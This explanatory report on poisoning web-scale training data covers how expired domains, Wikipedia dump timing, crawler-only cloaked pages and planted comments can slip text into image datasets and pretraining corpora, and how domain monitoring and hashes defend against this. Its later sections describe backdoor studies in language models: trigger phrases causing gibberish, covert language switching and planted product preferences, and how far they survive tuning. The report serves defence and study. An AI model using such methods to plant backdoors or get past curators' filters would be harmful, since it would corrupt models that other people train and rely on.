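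PD12M used a similar delay for images. It left two weeks between collecting the metadata from Wikimedia Commons and iNaturalist and downloading the pictures, so that volunteers had time to remove bad uploads. The delay works well against new files, but it would not stop someone from replacing an older file just before the download, though an outsider would have had to guess the timing.

### Changes to Wikipedia's dumps since the study

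Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the attack before publishing their paper, and researchers there acknowledged the vulnerability. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its dump process, but doesn't appear to have adopted either remedy.

In January 2026, the foundation decided to publish new XML exports alongside the old dumps and to produce both only once a month (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). It now discourages use of most of the old XML dumps but has no plans to remove the old "pages-articles" file, which contains the current text of the articles. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) gives reliability and the retirement of the old system as the reasons. Neither Phabricator task mentions poisoning, a random order or a holding period.

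Monthly dumps give attackers fewer opportunities, but a poisoned dump remains the latest version for longer. The old system still starts some of its dumps on the 1st of each month, so attackers can predict the date. If it still copies articles in order of their ID numbers, the original attack could still work on the "pages-articles" file.

The new exports draw on tables of stored revisions instead of copying the live articles one at a time. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes one such table, which contains the current version of every page and is updated daily. The 2022 method for predicting capture times therefore probably doesn't work on these exports. However, if a single update determines the contents of the whole export, an attacker would need to predict only one time instead of millions. Nobody seems to have measured how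 predictable that time is.

Each new export comes with SHA-256 hashes, which replace the older MD5 and SHA-1 ones, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). A client can use them to confirm that a file arrived intact, but a file that already contained a bad edit when it was exported will also match its hash.

The new data may also contain mistakes that affect moderation. Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* lists problems with reconciliation, the process that finds missing or mismatched revisions, and includes a question about whether the system is missing page deletions. If the system missed a deletion or a reversal, an export could contain bad text that moderators had already removed from the live site.

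Clients can apply a holding period without waiting for Wikimedia to add one. Wikipedia's full-history exports include old revisions and the time of each edit. For every article, a client could use the latest revision that had stood for at least a day before someone replaced it. This would exclude vandalism that editors reversed within a day, but the articles would be slightly older and the client would have to process terabytes of extra text.

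## Watching for changes of domain ownership

A client who wants to keep harmless changes but reject files from new owners has to find out which domains have changed owners since the curator's visit. No public record lists every such change, so the client has to infer them from registration records, DNS and certificates, each of which misses some.

### A monitoring procedure

1. The client reduces every URL to its registered domain, the part of the address that someone pays for. For images.harbourwalks.example, this is harbourwalks.example. Endings such as .co.uk have two parts, so the client needs the Public Suffix List, which records the endings under which people can register names.
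2. For each domain d, the client looks up r(d), the date when the current registration began, and compares it with t_i, the date of the curator's visit. If r(d) > t_i, someone has registered the name anew since then.
3. The client compares the domain's name servers (the machines that answer DNS queries for it), IP addresses and certificates with those from the time of the visit. A difference can reveal a new holder even if r(d) is unchanged.
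4. The client excludes the URLs on suspicious domains or sends them for review, and repeats the check before every later download.

The first step saves a lot of work, because the 408 million images in LAION-400M are on only 5.6 million domains. In the walking club example, the creation date would be 20 May 2023, almost two years after the curator's visit, so the client could drop lighthouse.jpg without inspecting it.

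If the index gives only a release date, the client has to guess t_i. The safe choice is the earliest date on which the curator could have started collecting. Using the release date would miss a domain that an attacker bought between the curator's visit and the release, which could have happened with COYO-700M.

Curators can use the same comparison to find domains that changed hands before anyone hashed their files, which a hash check can't detect. A curator who takes captions from an older crawl, as LAION did, could replace t_i with the crawl date and check the domains before publishing the index.

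### Registration records

Registries and registrars publish registration data through WHOIS, a text-based lookup service, and RDAP, its structured replacement. A record normally gives the registrar, the creation and expiry dates, and the name servers. The creation date is the most useful field because it resets when a registry deletes a name and someone registers it again.

Infoblox, which uses creation dates to count re-registered domains, notes that many country registries don't publish the date, although ICANN requires registries of generic endings to provide it. Infoblox also notes that a domain that changes owners before deletion typically keeps its old date. If the walking club's registrar had auctioned the name during the grace period instead of deleting it, the record could still show the club's original registration date, and the client would accept the ferry.

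Some records are also incomplete. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) examined a sample of 1.5 million domains that security tools had flagged as malicious and found no readable creation date in about 10% of its records.

The registrant's name would be better evidence than a date, but most records now omit it for privacy. Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of the Past*, therefore treat every registration after a deletion as a change of owner. They argue that the previous owner has had weeks to renew and rarely registers the domain again, though they can't verify this for individual domains. A change of registrar is even weaker evidence, since people often move domains between registrars without selling them.

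*Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016) reports that registries commonly allowed fewer than 1,000 WHOIS queries a day from one machine. At that rate, checking every domain in LAION-400M once would take more than 15 years. Companies sell faster access, but Lever and colleagues considered it too expensive for most researchers.

### Zone files, DNS and certificates

A zone file lists every domain under a top-level domain, such as .com, that has a name server. A name that disappears from the daily file and returns weeks later has probably lapsed and been registered by a new owner. One download covers all of .com, so query limits don't matter. In *Panning for gold.com*, Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues (2018) followed 28 million domains over nine months, using the .com, .net and .org zone files and lists from companies that catch expiring names.

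Many country registries, including those for .uk, .fr and .ca, don't publish zone files. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026), a study of trust that outlives domain ownership, adds that some registries update their files less often than others, which makes the date of a change uncertain. Its researchers were still trying to get true registration histories from a large registry to test the ownership periods they had inferred.

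DNS lookups can reveal a sale that left the creation date alone, because a new owner usually points the name at different servers. Lever and colleagues built a program called Alembic that looks for such changes in passive DNS data, which are stored records of past lookups. For each possible date of a change, it takes 14 days with observations, half before and half after, and adds three scores between 0 and 1:

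- **Infrastructure:** if A and B are the sets of IP addresses before and after the date, the score is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.
- **Lookups:** this score is higher if the number of daily lookups changed significantly.
- **Administration:** this score measures changes in the domain's SOA record, which names its main name server and an administrator's email address.

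A total near 3 suggests a new owner. However, when Lever and colleagues tested Alembic against 17,838 known ownership changes, only 25.5% had enough DNS observations around them for it to work. They had already excluded domains with very few lookups, so coverage of small photo sites would probably be worse.

Alembic also assumes that a buyer can't easily obtain a domain's old IP address and name servers. This assumption seems less safe for large hosting companies, where thousands of customers share the same servers and a buyer could open an account. An honest owner who changes hosts, however, looks like a new owner. If the new host also compresses photographs, the content changes at the same time.

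A lookup can also fail when a domain has not been sold. Lever and colleagues describe how the makers of the image editor Gimp forgot to renew gimp.org, then recovered it during the grace period after users noticed the outage.

Certificate logs are useful mainly for finding when a new holder set up encrypted access. Carlini and colleagues got certificates for the domains they bought, and anyone watching the public logs could have noticed them. But ordinary websites also get new certificates every few months, and the most common kind proves only that the applicant controls the domain. An attacker who serves images without encryption doesn't need a certificate.

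The client can learn more from the site's encryption key. If the site still uses the key it had at t_i, its operator has probably not changed, because buying a domain doesn't give the buyer the old owner's private key. A new key means little, though, because many sites replace their keys whenever they renew their certificates. Browsers once supported a similar check, called HTTP Public Key Pinning. Miramirkhani and colleagues (2022) explain in *Domains Do Change Their Spots* that pinning was hard to use and could lock visitors out of a site, and that a mismatch would not have shown whether the cause was an attack, a mistake or a harmless new owner.

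An old certificate does not guarantee that the old owner still holds the domain. Help Net Security's *Zombie linkages are keeping expired domains trusted for years*, which summarizes the *Zombies* study, reports that some certificates remain active after a domain has expired or changed owners.

For step 3, the client needs the name servers and keys as they were at t_i. Current records don't contain these, and commercial archives have gaps. The curator could save them during the original crawl with little extra storage, since one entry per domain is enough.

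### Changed content together with changed ownership

In their search for earlier attacks, Carlini and colleagues required both signs at once. In the notation above, a client using the same test would flag domain d if, for at least one of its images,

x_i' ≠ x_i and r(d) > t_i

When the researchers looked for domains in CC-3M where both the ownership and the content had changed, they found only three to investigate, and all three were false alarms. Changed content alone is nearly useless as a warning, because most of the domains in LAION-400M had at least one changed image. Changed ownership alone flags many domains that return an error for the old URLs, which download tools skip anyway.

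One was the squatter's advertisement, which a client cleaning a dataset would want to remove anyway. The other two were domains whose DNS records had lapsed without a change of owner, so a client would have lost good photographs. Comparing how the pictures looked cleared both domains, but an attacker could forge a near match. The client could also check whether a domain came back with its old name servers and IP address. That would be decent evidence of the same owner if the domain was hosted on a private server, but not if it was hosted by a large company.

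### How often domains get new owners

Buyers re-registered about 65,000 expired domains each day in the first half of 2026. Infoblox counted 50,400 of these under generic top-level domains, where they made up nearly 20% of all new registrations. The share was 24.5% for .com and almost 30% for .net and .xyz. These counts leave out domains that changed owners before deletion, so the total number of expired domains with new owners is higher.

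Verisign's *Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026) reports 401.6 million registered domains at the end of June. If buyers continued at the same pace for a year, they would re-register about 24 million names, or 5.9% of that total. At this rate, about 900 of LAION-400M's domains would get new owners every day. A client could use zone files to find the names that had disappeared and returned, then check their registration records even under the old WHOIS limits.

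The true rate for image datasets is probably lower. Muzammil and colleagues found that more than half of re-registered domains were first created in 2023 or later, so many must be short-lived names that never hosted a photo collection. Some domains also change hands repeatedly. Of the 1.5 million re-registered during the 32-day study, more than 210,000 had been re-registered at least twice.

Their daily average of 46,600 is close to Infoblox's later count, but they put re-registrations at only 1% of 144.6 million new registrations. That total is far too high for one month, at more than a third of all existing domains, so it presumably includes records that weren't new names. Infoblox's figure of 20% is more plausible.

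### How often new owners misuse them

| Study | Domains | Share later found malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Lever and colleagues | 179 million that expired between 2008 and 2015 | 0.015% on public blacklists |
| Miramirkhani and colleagues | 141,000 re-registered in 2017, with no known bad history | 1.2% within six months |
| Miramirkhani and colleagues | 3,893 re-registered in 2017, with a malicious history | 19.9% within six months |
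| Muzammil and colleagues | 66,000 re-registered in 2025 and looked up by Infoblox customers | 13.9% |

These rates differ mainly because the studies counted different domains. Lever and colleagues included every expired name, and most expired names are never re-registered. Miramirkhani and colleagues found that only about 10% were. Muzammil and colleagues classified only domains that people were still looking up, which are more attractive to criminals. The 9,171 malicious domains they found are 0.6% of all the re-registrations in their study, though some of the domains they didn't classify may also have been malicious.

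Lever and colleagues also report that 8.7% of blacklisted domains (27,758) had expired and changed owners before they appeared on a blacklist. These domains make up only 0.015% of the expired ones, so 8.7% is not the share of expired domains that turn malicious.

By May 2026, blocklists had flagged more than 8.4 million of the nearly 85 million generic domains registered in 2025, according to MacFie's (2026) summary of a report on domain abuse. That is about 10%, so a re-registered domain with a clean history doesn't seem especially likely to be malicious.

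None of these studies looked for poisoned training data, so the table can't show how many new owners would try to poison a dataset. Most of the malicious sites that Muzammil and colleagues newly discovered promoted gambling, and a server that replaces an image of a lighthouse with one of a ferry would not appear on any blacklist.

A client can justify excluding every re-registered domain, because even honest buyers rarely serve the old images. Miramirkhani and colleagues visited 375,537 re-registered domains a month after purchase and found that about 69% showed advertisements or a parking page, 18% returned errors, and less than 10.4% had real content. Excluding these domains automatically would lose very few good images, while reviewing thousands of them by hand would take a long time and might miss a careful attacker.

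So and colleagues tested how much traffic a buyer on a small budget could get from expired domains. They spent $1,464.64 to register 201 recently expired domains that had each received at least a million DNS lookups and that professional buyers had ignored. Over four months, the domains received 650 million requests from 5.5 million IP addresses. These counts measure exposure rather than misuse, but much of the traffic came from programs that kept contacting an old address, as a dataset downloader does.

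Traffic to expired domains doesn't always decline with time, and a URL that has been dead for years can start serving content again. Infoblox describes a domain that a marketing service once used to deliver files to major media websites. The domain expired after another company bought the service, and the old links returned nothing for years. In February 2026, a criminal group registered it and began sending the websites' visitors to malware. A monitor should therefore keep dead domains on its list.

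A single expiry can also affect many websites. Muzammil and colleagues found that netdna-ssl.com, which had delivered images and other files for sites across the web, expired in July 2025 and got a new owner. Infoblox customers looked up more than 15,000 of its subdomains. A dataset that listed images there would be exposed to the new owner, even if none of the websites that used the service had changed hands.

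### Two working systems

The Python repository PyPI has a similar problem with its users' email addresses. Someone who buys a user's expired domain can request a password reset, receive the email and take over the account. According to PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025), this happened to at least one project, in 2022.

PyPI now uses a commercial domain-status service to check the domains of its users' email addresses. When a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI marks the addresses on it as unverified and stops sending password resets to them. It had done this for more than 1,800 addresses by 18 August 2025, about 1,500 of them in a first batch in early June and the rest at roughly four a day.

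The announcement mentions both daily checks and a 30-day interval, so PyPI probably runs the program every day but checks each domain about once a month. This is often enough for generic top-level domains, because their redemption period also lasts 30 days and PyPI can act before an attacker gets the domain. But some country-code domains have a shorter recovery period or none.

PyPI doesn't try to detect domain transfers that happen without an expiry, because it assumes both parties agreed to them. This assumption fails when a registrar auctions a domain during the grace period, since the old holder may have just forgotten to renew. If such auctions are as common as complaints to ICANN suggest, PyPI could be missing many transfers.

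A curator could copy this system by publishing a regularly updated list of domains in redemption. Clients would skip URLs on those domains, which don't work at that stage anyway, and would keep skipping them if the domain later reappeared with a new creation date. If the original owner renewed, the curator could take the domain off the list. None of the image datasets discussed here appears to have such a list.

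Google Search also looks at what the new owner does with the domain. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a policy against buying expired domains mainly to manipulate search rankings with content of little value. Its example is a former medical site that now hosts casino pages. A genuine new site on an old domain is allowed. According to its current policy page, Google finds violations through automated systems and human review, and may lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results.

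One site Google removed was The Hairpin, a magazine that closed in 2018 and whose domain expired in 2023. Search Engine Journal reports that the buyer filled it with AI-generated articles, kept some of the original ones and replaced their authors' names. Google doesn't say in either document how many domains it has penalized, so it is hard to judge how well the policy works.

Google's policy, like the test by Carlini and colleagues, depends on both ownership and content, which protects honest buyers. It would be a poor defence for a dataset because a poisoner doesn't need search traffic and could serve only pictures at the old URLs, leaving Google no low-quality pages to find. Google also has to judge the buyer's purpose, while a dataset client can reject a changed file without knowing why it changed.

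### Changes of control without a new registration

Some changes of control don't reset the creation date. The simplest is the sale of a working website along with its domain name. Lever and colleagues found eight successive registrants for clicky.info between 2006 and 2014, and not every change followed an expiry. RDAP may show that a domain moved to another registrar, but a sale between two customers of the same registrar can leave no such trace. If the buyer also keeps the old host, the name servers and IP address stay the same.

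Hackers can replace pictures without acquiring the domain. According to Google's policy page, they may subtly alter existing pages and show the changes only to certain visitors, so the owner may not notice. Ownership signals would show no change, because the owner is the same.

Someone else can also gain control of a domain's traffic by buying the domain of its name servers. Lever and colleagues describe how Benedictine University used outside name servers as backups for ben.edu. The domain of those servers expired in 2012, and a marketing company bought it and began directing the university's visitors to an advertising site. The redirection was intermittent because it happened only when a visitor's lookup reached one of the backup servers. The registration of ben.edu had not changed, so to catch such cases a client would have to monitor the domains of the name servers as well.

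Cloud storage creates a similar risk. A website may keep its photographs in a *bucket*, a named storage area at a company such as Amazon, and link to an address that contains the bucket's name. If the owner deletes the bucket and the provider releases the name, another customer may be able to reuse it and serve new files at the old URLs. The cloud company owns the registered domain throughout, so the domain's creation date does not reveal the change.

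The same problem can occur without a change of domain ownership. Suppose images.harbourwalks.example had a CNAME record, a DNS entry that forwards one name to another, pointing to a bucket that the club later deleted. Whoever then claimed the bucket's name would control the club's image addresses. Infoblox calls this a dangling CNAME attack. A client could look for it by following each CNAME to its final destination, but would still need a way to tell whether the bucket had a new owner.

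Like expired domains, hosting accounts can change hands when a platform lets new users claim the names of deleted accounts. The Public Suffix List helps a little because it includes some of these platforms, which lets a client treat each user's site as a separate domain. But usernames have no registration records. Some platforms give every account a permanent ID number, which a curator could save at t_i and a client could check later. Without one, the client has to compare the downloaded file with the original or its hash.

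## How changed web pages enter text pretraining corpora

A language model gains most of its knowledge during *pretraining*, when it learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text. Developers share large text collections, or *corpora*, for pretraining, and most of the open ones are centralized datasets. FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3, for example, consist of text that the curators have already extracted from web pages, so a later change to a page can't alter an existing copy.

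Nearly all of this text comes from Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues put its share at 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and 100% for DCLM and FineWeb. Common Crawl keeps the servers' original responses in WARC files, so a curator who re-extracts text from an old crawl still uses the pages as they were when crawled.

Someone who buys an expired domain can get text into the next crawl, or into a corpus rebuilt from a list of URLs. A curator may also accept the new owner's text because the site used to publish good material.

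### The next crawl of a bought domain

Common Crawl collects web pages about once a month. Suppose its crawler returns to harbourwalks.example in September 2023, after the attacker has bought the walking club's old domain. A page that used to describe a coastal walk now contains the attacker's text. The crawler stores this text under the same address with a new date, and the club's own page survives only in the older crawls. Anyone who builds a corpus from the new crawl may train on the attacker's text.

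Carlini and colleagues described this attack in an appendix to the first version of their paper. It resembles split-view poisoning because the attacker buys an expired domain, and frontrunning poisoning because the bad text ends up in a snapshot. The attacker faces no moderators on a domain they own, so they only have to keep it and wait for the crawler, whereas a Wikipedia vandal has to act shortly before the snapshot.

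The attacker also has more freedom than with an image dataset, where the captions and the list of URLs are fixed. A page of text has no separate caption, so the attacker writes the whole training example. The attacker can also add links to new pages and subdomains for the crawler to find and collect, so the number of poisoned pages doesn't depend on how many pages the old site had.

Carlini and colleagues studied how practical this attack would be but, for ethical reasons, did not carry it out. Scanning ten years of Common Crawl's index for suitable domains cost them $0.84 in computing fees. They also checked how often the crawler had visited domains they owned. One domain accounted for more than 90% of the recorded visits, while others, some bought as early as December 2020, received far fewer.

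Researchers concluded that Common Crawl seems to give a domain lower priority if it fails to return a working page in several crawls in a row. This would favour attackers who buy domains that have only just expired. A domain that goes through the full expiry process is offline for at least 35 days and will probably miss a crawl, whereas one that a registrar auctions early may not miss any. The evidence for lower priority is weak, though, because the researchers' own server answered requests with "not found" errors, which may have reduced crawling.

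The crawl of September and October 2022 covered 3.15 billion pages on 34 million registered domains. At the yearly rate of 5.9% estimated in the previous section, about 2 million of those domains would change owners each year. The true number could be quite different, and most of the new owners would show only advertisements or errors. Still, recrawls must regularly pick up text from people who had nothing to do with the original site.

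### Corpora rebuilt from old links

Some text corpora start from a list of links. OpenAI built WebText, the training set for its 2019 model GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. The votes were an easily obtained sign that people had found a page worth reading. The version used for GPT-2 included no links from after December 2017 and contained about eight million documents.

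OpenAI never released WebText, so other people rebuilt it. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made OpenWebText, released in 2019, by taking links from an archive of Reddit posts and downloading the pages again. The research group EleutherAI did the same in 2020 for OpenWebText2, using posts from 2005 to April 2020.

People mostly vote on a Reddit post within days, so votes for a link posted in 2006 reflect the page as it was then. EleutherAI downloaded whatever the server returned 14 years later. If the domain had expired and someone else had registered it by then, the new owner's text could have entered the corpus because of votes for the old page.

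Both rebuilt corpora are distributed as text rather than as lists of links, so anyone who downloads OpenWebText today gets the pages as its creators fetched them. Changed pages can enter if someone uses the old links to build a new version from the live web. There is no sign that anyone has poisoned either corpus.

A list that points to stored pages avoids this problem. Google first published C4, another widely used corpus, as a program that rebuilds the text from one Common Crawl snapshot, so everyone who runs it starts from the same pages.

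### Trust in an old address

The FineWeb and Dolma 3 pipelines also remove pages whose URLs are on a blocklist. A domain that belonged to a walking club for ten years is unlikely to be on such a list when someone else buys it.

A curator who picks trustworthy sites by hand takes a greater risk, because text from those sites may get fewer checks or more weight in training. For example, if a curator's list of good magazines included The Hairpin and was still in use after 2023, the corpus would have gained the AI-generated articles that the domain's buyer published there. Carlini and colleagues use the term *residual trust* for trust that stays with a domain after its owner has gone. Their examples come from ordinary cybercrime, and there seem to be no figures on how often residual trust affects text corpora.

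### How far a megabyte goes

Common Crawl is too large for anyone to poison a substantial part of it. But curators keep only a small part of each crawl, so text that passes their filters makes up a much larger share of the finished corpus than of the crawl. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with CC-100, a collection of text in about 100 languages taken from Common Crawl. They assume an attacker adds 1 MB of text, all of which passes the filters. The sizes in the table are calculated from their percentages.

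| Dataset | Implied size | Share taken up by 1 MB |
|---|---|---|
| One Common Crawl snapshot | 400 TB | 2.5 in a billion |
| CC-100, English | 83 GB | 1.2 in 100,000 |
| CC-100, Oromo | 11 MB | 9.1% |

Filtering would therefore increase the attacker's share of the English text by a factor of about 4,800. In Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia, one megabyte would be a large part of the training text.

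The last two shares may be too high. If the 11 MB doesn't already include the attacker's 1 MB, the share is one twelfth, or 8.3%. CC-100's files are also compressed, and if the calculation used their compressed sizes, both shares are several times too high. Small languages would still be much easier to fill with planted text than English, provided the attacker can write text that passes as the language.

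### How many poisoned documents a model needs

Even a share of 1.2 in 100,000 could be harmful, because the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch.

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The team trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination, the team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random, and repeated every run three times.

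Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. To check for it, the team gave the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured the *perplexity* of their answers. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable.

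With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 was enough to noticeably degrade the text. With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't work. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but it took no more poisoned documents to backdoor it.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Those tokens are probably one or two megabytes of text, so the 1 MB in the example by Carlini and colleagues is close to a realistic amount.

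In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

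The number 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models much smaller than today's leading ones, so it is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complicated behaviours would need more examples. They also put the documents straight into the training data, so the gibberish didn't have to pass a curator's filters.

### The chance that a planted comment gets through

Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison those filters would remove. Their figure of 0.13% for comments planted on other people's websites is the product of three probabilities:

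P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For the first number, they scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. They simulated the attack by replacing existing comments with questions and answers of about 37 words. A program that extracts the main text from a page kept 71.9% of these replacements. Finally, they ran the remaining pages through the filters for Dolma 3. General rules on things like length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, language checks passed 40.4% of those, and a quality-scoring program passed 47.1% of those, so 5.5% passed all three stages.

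The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead. To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages.

The first probability may be too high because some pages that show comments require an account or block automated posting. Graf and colleagues separately found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with a comment system let people post without an account. If the same share of the 3.4% did, and the attacker used only those pages, the overall chance would fall to about 0.03% and the attacker would need about 820,000 pages. The filter results come from only one pipeline, and other developers may filter more or less strictly.

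Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on poisoned pages. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, but a trigger phrase survived in only 6.7% and random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting would therefore remove most poison of the kind that Souly and colleagues used, but would often leave fluent false claims in place.

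### Why an attacker's own pages are different

The 0.13% can't simply be reused for a bought domain, because most of the steps are different.

| Step | Comment on someone else's page | Page on a bought domain |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the text online | 3.4% | Certain |
| Getting the crawler to visit | Not counted, because the pages came from a crawl | Unknown |
| Surviving text extraction | 71.9% | Probably higher, because the poison is the main text |
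| Passing the filters | 5.5% | Depends on what the attacker writes |

The filters accept or reject whole documents, so a comment is usually kept or removed with the rest of its page. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than the poisoned ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. An attacker who buys a domain writes the full text of each page and can test it with the published filters before putting it online.

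Owning the pages also has disadvantages for an attacker. If the domain gets onto a blocklist, the attacker loses every page. Curators remove near-duplicates, which could delete most of a site whose pages resemble each other. Posting comments across thousands of websites largely avoids both problems.

### Junk pages in Common Crawl

Some website owners already publish bad text for crawlers on purpose, usually in protest against AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed the output of several tools that do this. Nepenthes is a *crawler tarpit*, which traps a crawler in endless linked pages of generated text. Poison Fountain instead supplies readable text and code with deliberate mistakes. In a manual check of 322 Poison Fountain documents, 68% had at least one error, such as an invented fact or broken logic.

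The team collected the addresses of eight websites that people on Reddit had disclosed as serving such text, and looked them up in the six Common Crawl releases from January to June 2026. Three of them had got their output into the archive:

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents | Archived pages that pass FineWeb's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 | Too few text pages to say |
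| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 | 3.0% |
| A blogger's own tarpit | 179 | 55 | 69.1% |

The other five failed for ordinary reasons. For example, one blocked AI crawlers, and another returned only messages that the crawler was making too many requests.

These rates depend heavily on the page. Both tarpits serve meaningless text, but the blogger's pages are more like normal articles in the features the filters check. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the format of those pages, filled it with generated text, and found that 91.9% passed FineWeb's filters. When they left out the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed. DCLM's filters rejected every page in both versions.

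If FineWeb's curators processed the 2026 crawls as before, about 15 of the Nepenthes pages and 38 of the blogger's would remain. That is well short of 250, and none of these pages contains a planned backdoor.

The captures also roughly indicate how quickly one domain could deliver poison. Nepenthes generates unlimited new pages for crawlers, yet Common Crawl stored only about 85 a month. If 69.1% of them passed the filters, a single domain would need more than four months to get 250 documents into the finished text. An attacker could shorten this by buying several domains. Delivery might also be faster on a normal site, because Nepenthes deliberately responds slowly.

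At least one junk page has reached a released corpus. FineWeb covers crawls only up to June 2025, so Zhang and colleagues searched two crawls from that year, in which Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages. They found one of the 36 among more than 443 million FineWeb documents from these crawls. Its text mentions "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. FineWeb's timestamp for the page matches Common Crawl's capture time to the second, so both copies come from the same visit.

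At the 3.0% survival rate, about one of the 36 captures should survive, and one page did. This is good evidence that deliberately bad text can get from a website into a published corpus. But the tools' developers ran these websites themselves, so the study doesn't show how often a crawler returns to an expired domain after someone buys it. Zhang and colleagues also didn't train a model on the junk text.

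### Pages that only crawlers see

A server can recognise a crawler, for example by its network address or the name it sends with each request, and give it a different page from the one people see.

Iocaine, a third tool in the study by Zhang and colleagues, sits in front of an ordinary website and returns generated pages only to requests that look like a crawler's. Common Crawl stored 4,353 distinct junk documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, one for documentation and one for code. That is almost eight times as many as it stored from the three sites in the table. Human visitors presumably saw the normal pages, although Zhang and colleagues don't report comparing the two versions.

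Few of these documents would enter a model's training data. When the team ran Iocaine locally, none of its pages passed FineWeb's filters and only 3.8% passed C4's, because the pages contained little more than titles, metadata and links. These low rates are due to the text Iocaine generates, and someone else could serve fluent articles in the same way.

The buyer of harbourwalks.example could show human visitors a copy of the walking club's old site and serve the poisoned text only to Common Crawl. Former members, or a curator who opened the page in a browser, would see nothing wrong. However, anyone could look up the page in Common Crawl's public archive and see what the crawler received.

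The difference can also hinder an attacker. Common Crawl stores a page without running its JavaScript, the code that many sites use to load content in the browser. One of the five sites that failed to reach the archive had this problem. Graf and colleagues found the same problem when they examined more than a million automated advertising slots in Common Crawl. They found no text advertisements, because most of the slots were still empty when the crawler saved the page. An attacker who wants to reach Common Crawl therefore has to put the text directly into the page.

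### What remains after instruction tuning

Developers usually train a pretrained model on examples of good answers before releasing it. This step, called *instruction tuning*, can weaken what the model learned from poisoned pages.

Graf and colleagues measured the effect on five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They mixed in short texts that favoured one company or product over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model preferred new statements favouring the promoted side, before and after tuning on clean examples. The table gives the increase over an unpoisoned model of the same size, in percentage points, for three of the models and two amounts of poison.

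| Model size | 0.001% poison, before tuning | After | 0.1% poison, before tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, even the smallest amount of poison clearly shifted the larger models. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 0.001% was about 520,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. Tuning removed most of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest about 14%. Graf and colleagues say that the two largest models kept less than 15%, but this is true only at the highest dose. At the lowest dose, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about 21%.

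Each score is based on only 60 test comparisons, so the remaining differences of two or three points could be chance. The poison's format also mattered. The results in the table come from poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the team removed all the speaker labels, which makes the text look more like an ordinary web page, no measurable effect remained in the largest model after tuning.

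Souly and colleagues got a similar result for their German backdoor. They tuned the poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model on German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. In a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had poisoned during later training, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. The defender's task was easier in this test than it would be in practice, because the examples corrected exactly the behaviour that the backdoor produced, and a real developer wouldn't know what to correct.

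A hidden trigger may also survive tuning better than a general preference, since clean tuning examples are unlikely to contain it. Souly and colleagues call the earlier evidence inconclusive. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that a gibberish backdoor survived tuning, while one that made the model answer harmful requests mostly didn't. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but they planted the backdoors after pretraining.

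## Which checks work on web text

Anyone who downloads a finished corpus such as FineWeb can check it with ordinary hashes. The check rejects no good data, because the curator stores the files and they don't change.

The hashes don't cover how the text got into the corpus, though, so a page that was already poisoned when the crawler collected it would also have a matching hash.

A recrawl has no trusted earlier version to match, because the crawler returns to a page to collect new content. Carlini and colleagues add that a page can change by any amount between visits, so a large change alone isn't suspicious.

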